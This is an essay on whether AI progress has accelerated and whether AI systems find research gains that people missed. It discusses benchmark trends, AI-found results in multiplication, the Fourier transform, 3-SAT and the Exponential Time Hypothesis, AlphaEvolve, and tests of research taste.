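Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight kinds of curve by how well they predicted later results. On three of four measures, the best description was a one-off jump when reasoning models arrived, followed by progress two to three times as fast as before. The fourth measure, which gives models only five attempts to write working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The three measures that showed acceleration mostly cover mathematics and programming, where labs can easily use reinforcement learning.

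This makes the prediction about spending hard to test, because more money can steepen the trend, and a jump of the same size then equals fewer years of progress. For example, o1 was 8.4 points above the old trend line, which is 1.3 years of progress at the old rate but only seven months at the new one.

The extra speed may also be temporary. *METR Time Horizons*, written after the January update, attributed tenfold yearly growth to rapidly rising spending on reinforcement learning, and expected a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once that spending became a large part of the total. METR's November figure still equals growth of about tenfold a year. When the slowdown comes, a jump of the same size will equal more years of progress at the slower rate, even if research has not changed.

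More money also pays for more releases. If a company raises its score by six points in three releases instead of one, the record looks smoother, even though the research may have moved just as fast. Companies can also withhold a large advance, which a chart of public models would then miss or show late. Anthropic did not release Claude Mythos Preview to the general public in April 2026, and its own analysis put the model above the previous trend. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, progress up to that model was 1.9 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where Anthropic split the data.

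Measuring jumps in compute avoids some of these problems, since a gain worth ten times as much compute does not shrink when budgets grow. Epoch AI estimated that the new reasoning methods were worth about ten times as much compute, which equals 1.6 years of growth in training compute at the usual rate. Christiano allowed for perhaps one gain of this size in each important task. Reasoning may have been that gain for mathematics and programming, and he would find a second one as large in either field much harder to explain.

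## Do AI systems find gains that human researchers missed?

AI systems have found many improvements that people missed, most clearly in mathematics and theoretical computer science. According to *Open No More* (2026), a post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on October 6, 2026, in which its AI solved 372 major open problems. How easy a gain is to find depends on who is looking, so a field that people have searched thoroughly may still hold easy gains for AI. AI research could be such a field.

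### Faster multiplication

People have also overlooked simple ideas for a long time. For millennia, mathematicians believed that the method taught in schools was the fastest way to multiply, until Anatoly Karatsuba, a 23-year-old student, found a faster one in 1960, as Murtagh (2026) recounts in *Mathematicians still don’t know the fastest way to multiply numbers*. For 12 × 34, the school method multiplies four pairs of digits. Karatsuba's method needs only three multiplications: 1 × 3 = 3, 2 × 4 = 8 and (1 + 2) × (3 + 4) = 21. Subtracting 3 and 8 from 21 leaves 10, the number of tens, so the answer is 300 + 100 + 8, or 408. Applying this repeatedly saves a lot of work on long numbers. A child can follow the method, so the main obstacle was probably the belief that nothing better existed.

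Later methods for multiplying very long numbers use the Fourier transform. *What AI math is like*, by Ethereum co-founder vitalik.eth (2026), uses 1234 × 5678 as an example. Multiplying every digit of one number by every digit of the other, and adding the products that belong to the same decimal place, gives 5, 16, 34, 60, 61, 52 and 32. Carrying the tens then gives 7,006,652. With long numbers, the Fourier transform gets those sums much faster. It converts both lists of digits into a form in which the computer only has to multiply matching entries, and a reverse transform then recovers the sums.

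According to Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, the best earlier method for multiplying n-bit integers took about n log n steps, and most experts thought this was optimal. Harvey had devised that method with Joris van der Hoeven, and OpenAI's AI built on it to get below n log n. The new method splits the transform into many small ones and runs them side by side, so that huge numbers of identical steps can be done in large batches. This takes slightly less work than doing them separately.

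The new method takes about n(log n)^(1−ε) steps, where ε was 2^−182 in the first version. For a number a billion bits long, that would save less than one part in 10^54, even if the method had no extra overhead. Harvey still considers it an enormous improvement, because theorists care about how the saving grows as n increases without limit, and the savings from earlier improvements since 1971 grew far more slowly.

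Harvey spent two weeks on the result, mostly asking Claude to explain it, and understood only a small part of it. Claude seemed to take in the whole paper within minutes.

### Where the gains end

Methods for computing the Fourier transform itself soon improved much more. The standard method, from 1965, takes about N log N operations for N samples. In October, OpenAI's AI reduced that by a factor of a tiny power of log N. Seven weeks later, it proved that about N√(log N) operations are enough and that no method can do better in the standard theoretical model, as Maier (2026) explains in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and an outside blogger rebuilt it and reran the check within a day.

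Little will change in practice. For a million samples, log N is about 20 and its square root is about 4.5, so even a perfect program could be only four or five times as fast. The theoretical model also counts only arithmetic, while real programs spend much of their time moving data. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of the October 6 results, but expected uses to emerge once mathematicians understood the ideas behind them.

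OpenAI's AI also found the limit for multiplying matrices, the operation that takes up most of the computation in a language model. It proved that the number of steps for two n-by-n matrices has to grow roughly as n^2.25. Aaronson (2026) reports in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that colleagues had often expressed extreme confidence that the exponent was 2, which would have allowed a larger gain than actually exists. Nobody has a similar proof for training AI, so researchers can't calculate how much training can still improve.

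### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Later in October, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that their AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. A 3-SAT puzzle has n true-or-false variables and a list of conditions, such as "A is true, B is false, or C is true." The question is whether any choice of values satisfies every condition.

Trying every choice takes up to 2^n attempts. The hypothesis, from 1999, allowed for cleverer methods but said that all of them need at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. With c at 0.1, for example, every ten extra variables would double the time. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the exponent in OpenAI's method grows in proportion to

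n × (log log n)/√(log n)

The fraction shrinks towards zero as n grows, so for any c the method eventually needs fewer than 2^(cn) steps.

Experts had thought such a result unlikely but not impossible. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016), Fortnow wrote that nobody could be completely confident in a stronger version of the hypothesis, but that computer scientists probably wouldn't disprove it soon.

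The search seems to have been cheap. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of its method on October 16, with no human input, in 14 million output tokens. At an assumed price of $100 per million tokens, that would cost $1,400, excluding the cost of training the model and of failed attempts at other problems. In OpenAI's October 6 release, the AI had solved fewer than 10% of the problems the company gave it. At that success rate and $1,400 per attempt, each success would cost at least $14,000, still far less than a researcher's annual salary.

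Both companies' proofs have Lean versions. Even after a Lean check, people must confirm that the theorem in the code is the one they meant, as Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) points out. Szeider did this for OpenAI's proof in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* and found that the Lean version states the theorem correctly, though with a slightly weaker bound than OpenAI's paper.

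Szeider also worked out that the method tries every possibility on any puzzle with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses (the conditions in the list). The observable universe has about 2^266 atoms, so no computer could ever store a puzzle large enough to benefit. Fortnow expects that no version will beat the programs already used for such puzzles (Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland*, 2026).

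### Could people have found it?

Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali each posted a simpler proof within two days of OpenAI's announcement. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an elementary 18-page proof (Cook, 2026, *An elementary refutation of ETH*). The refutation did not require mathematics beyond human understanding.

But it is much easier to simplify a proof than to find one. O'Donnell and Kintali knew that the hypothesis was false and had a working method to start from. Mazor and Pass say that the main ideas in their proof are their own, but they used ChatGPT extensively to learn about the problem and explore possible constructions. The speed of the follow-up work is therefore weak evidence that people had been close to an answer before October.

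People may have been able to find such gains but had little reason to look. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that experts and students may spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard. Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard said of an earlier OpenAI result that people had probably made less progress because they believed the conjecture was true (Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*). A young researcher risks their career by spending three years trying to refute something that most colleagues believe, while a company can have an AI model try with a small amount of compute.

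Anthropic says the two companies found their refutations independently and at about the same time, after people had gone 27 years without one. That suggests the problem had become easy for the newest models. It was not an easy gain for people, because they had no good reason to expect the search to succeed.

### Better AI from AI

A better way to train AI is useful only if it works on real chips at an affordable scale. Google DeepMind reported practical gains in May 2025 from AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. AlphaEvolve found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing capacity. It also made one calculation used to train Gemini 23% faster, which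 cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

A 1% cut is a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.01 and would save $1 million on a $100 million run. The scheduling rule was probably worth far more, since 0.7% of Alphabet's 2025 capital expenditure was about $640 million. Google already had strong reasons to tune both systems carefully, so AlphaEvolve's results show that valuable improvements can remain even in a well-searched area. But these results refined existing programs and didn't introduce new ideas about how AI should learn.

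*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tests something closer to research, using eight open-ended problems typical of work at frontier labs. An AI model designs the experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent, the same one for every model, runs the experiments. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on an H100 chip, or about $80 at $2 an hour. Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, and compared the models with the best expert attempt.

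Claude Opus 5.5 did best. It was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts, reaching the same score with about 43% as much compute for experiments. Its average run also cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. However, the 95% range for its efficiency advantage is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37 times, and the best of a few recruited experts may be much less skilled than the best researcher at a frontier lab.

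The models' efficiency at reaching a given result with fewer experiments has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Their final scores have not yet begun to improve faster in the same way. TasteVal also gives the model a problem to work on, so it doesn't test whether AI can choose a good one.

### Work that is hard to check

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued in November 2026, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. The October proofs and AlphaEvolve's programs came from tasks with checkable answers. A computer can reject a wrong proof or measure a program's speed without anyone judging whether the idea was interesting.

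A computer can't score a research proposal in the same way, and even experts don't always agree on which of two proposals is better. Anthropic built a test from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, using experienced researchers' preferences as the answers, and estimated that human researchers agree with them about 77% of the time. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked six models to propose research using only papers available in 2025, then compared over 90,000 proposals with what people published in 2026. The models often chose the same broad directions but were far behind on specific approaches.

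However, that comparison is little help in judging whether AI systems find ideas that human researchers missed. A brilliant idea that no researcher had thought of, such as a way to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, would lower the model's score because it would not match any published paper.

AI can also produce new concepts when a computer can check the result. One of the October 6 proofs settled the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for years, and wrote that the AI's proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". Fortnow still doubts that AI will come up, without human help, with the new techniques needed for P versus NP, the field's most famous open problem, but admits that in 2022 he did not imagine AI would be finding proofs within five years.

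Automatic tests can partly check a conceptual gain in AI. They can't score the first step, which is deciding what is wrong with current methods and thinking of an alternative. Once the idea exists, though, a computer can train a small model with it and measure the loss. That makes AI research more like mathematics than like history or politics, and is a good reason to expect AI to find some conceptual gains.

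The small test is much less reliable than a proof, though, because a training run shows only what happened at one size, with one set of data and settings. A proof about 3-SAT covers puzzles of every size. A search based on small trials would also have rejected OpenAI's 3-SAT method, because the method does no better than exhaustive search on any puzzle a computer can hold. Such a search could similarly reject a learning method that helps only very large models.

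Luck can make a useless method look like an improvement. Suppose a lab has AI test 10,000 new learning methods at $80 each, or $800,000 in total. If 1% of useless methods beat the standard one by chance, the lab will have about 100 false leads. Retesting those at $10,000 each would cost another $1 million, and any that survived would need trials costing millions more. AI can make ideas and small experiments very cheap, but the lab still has to pay for large experiments.
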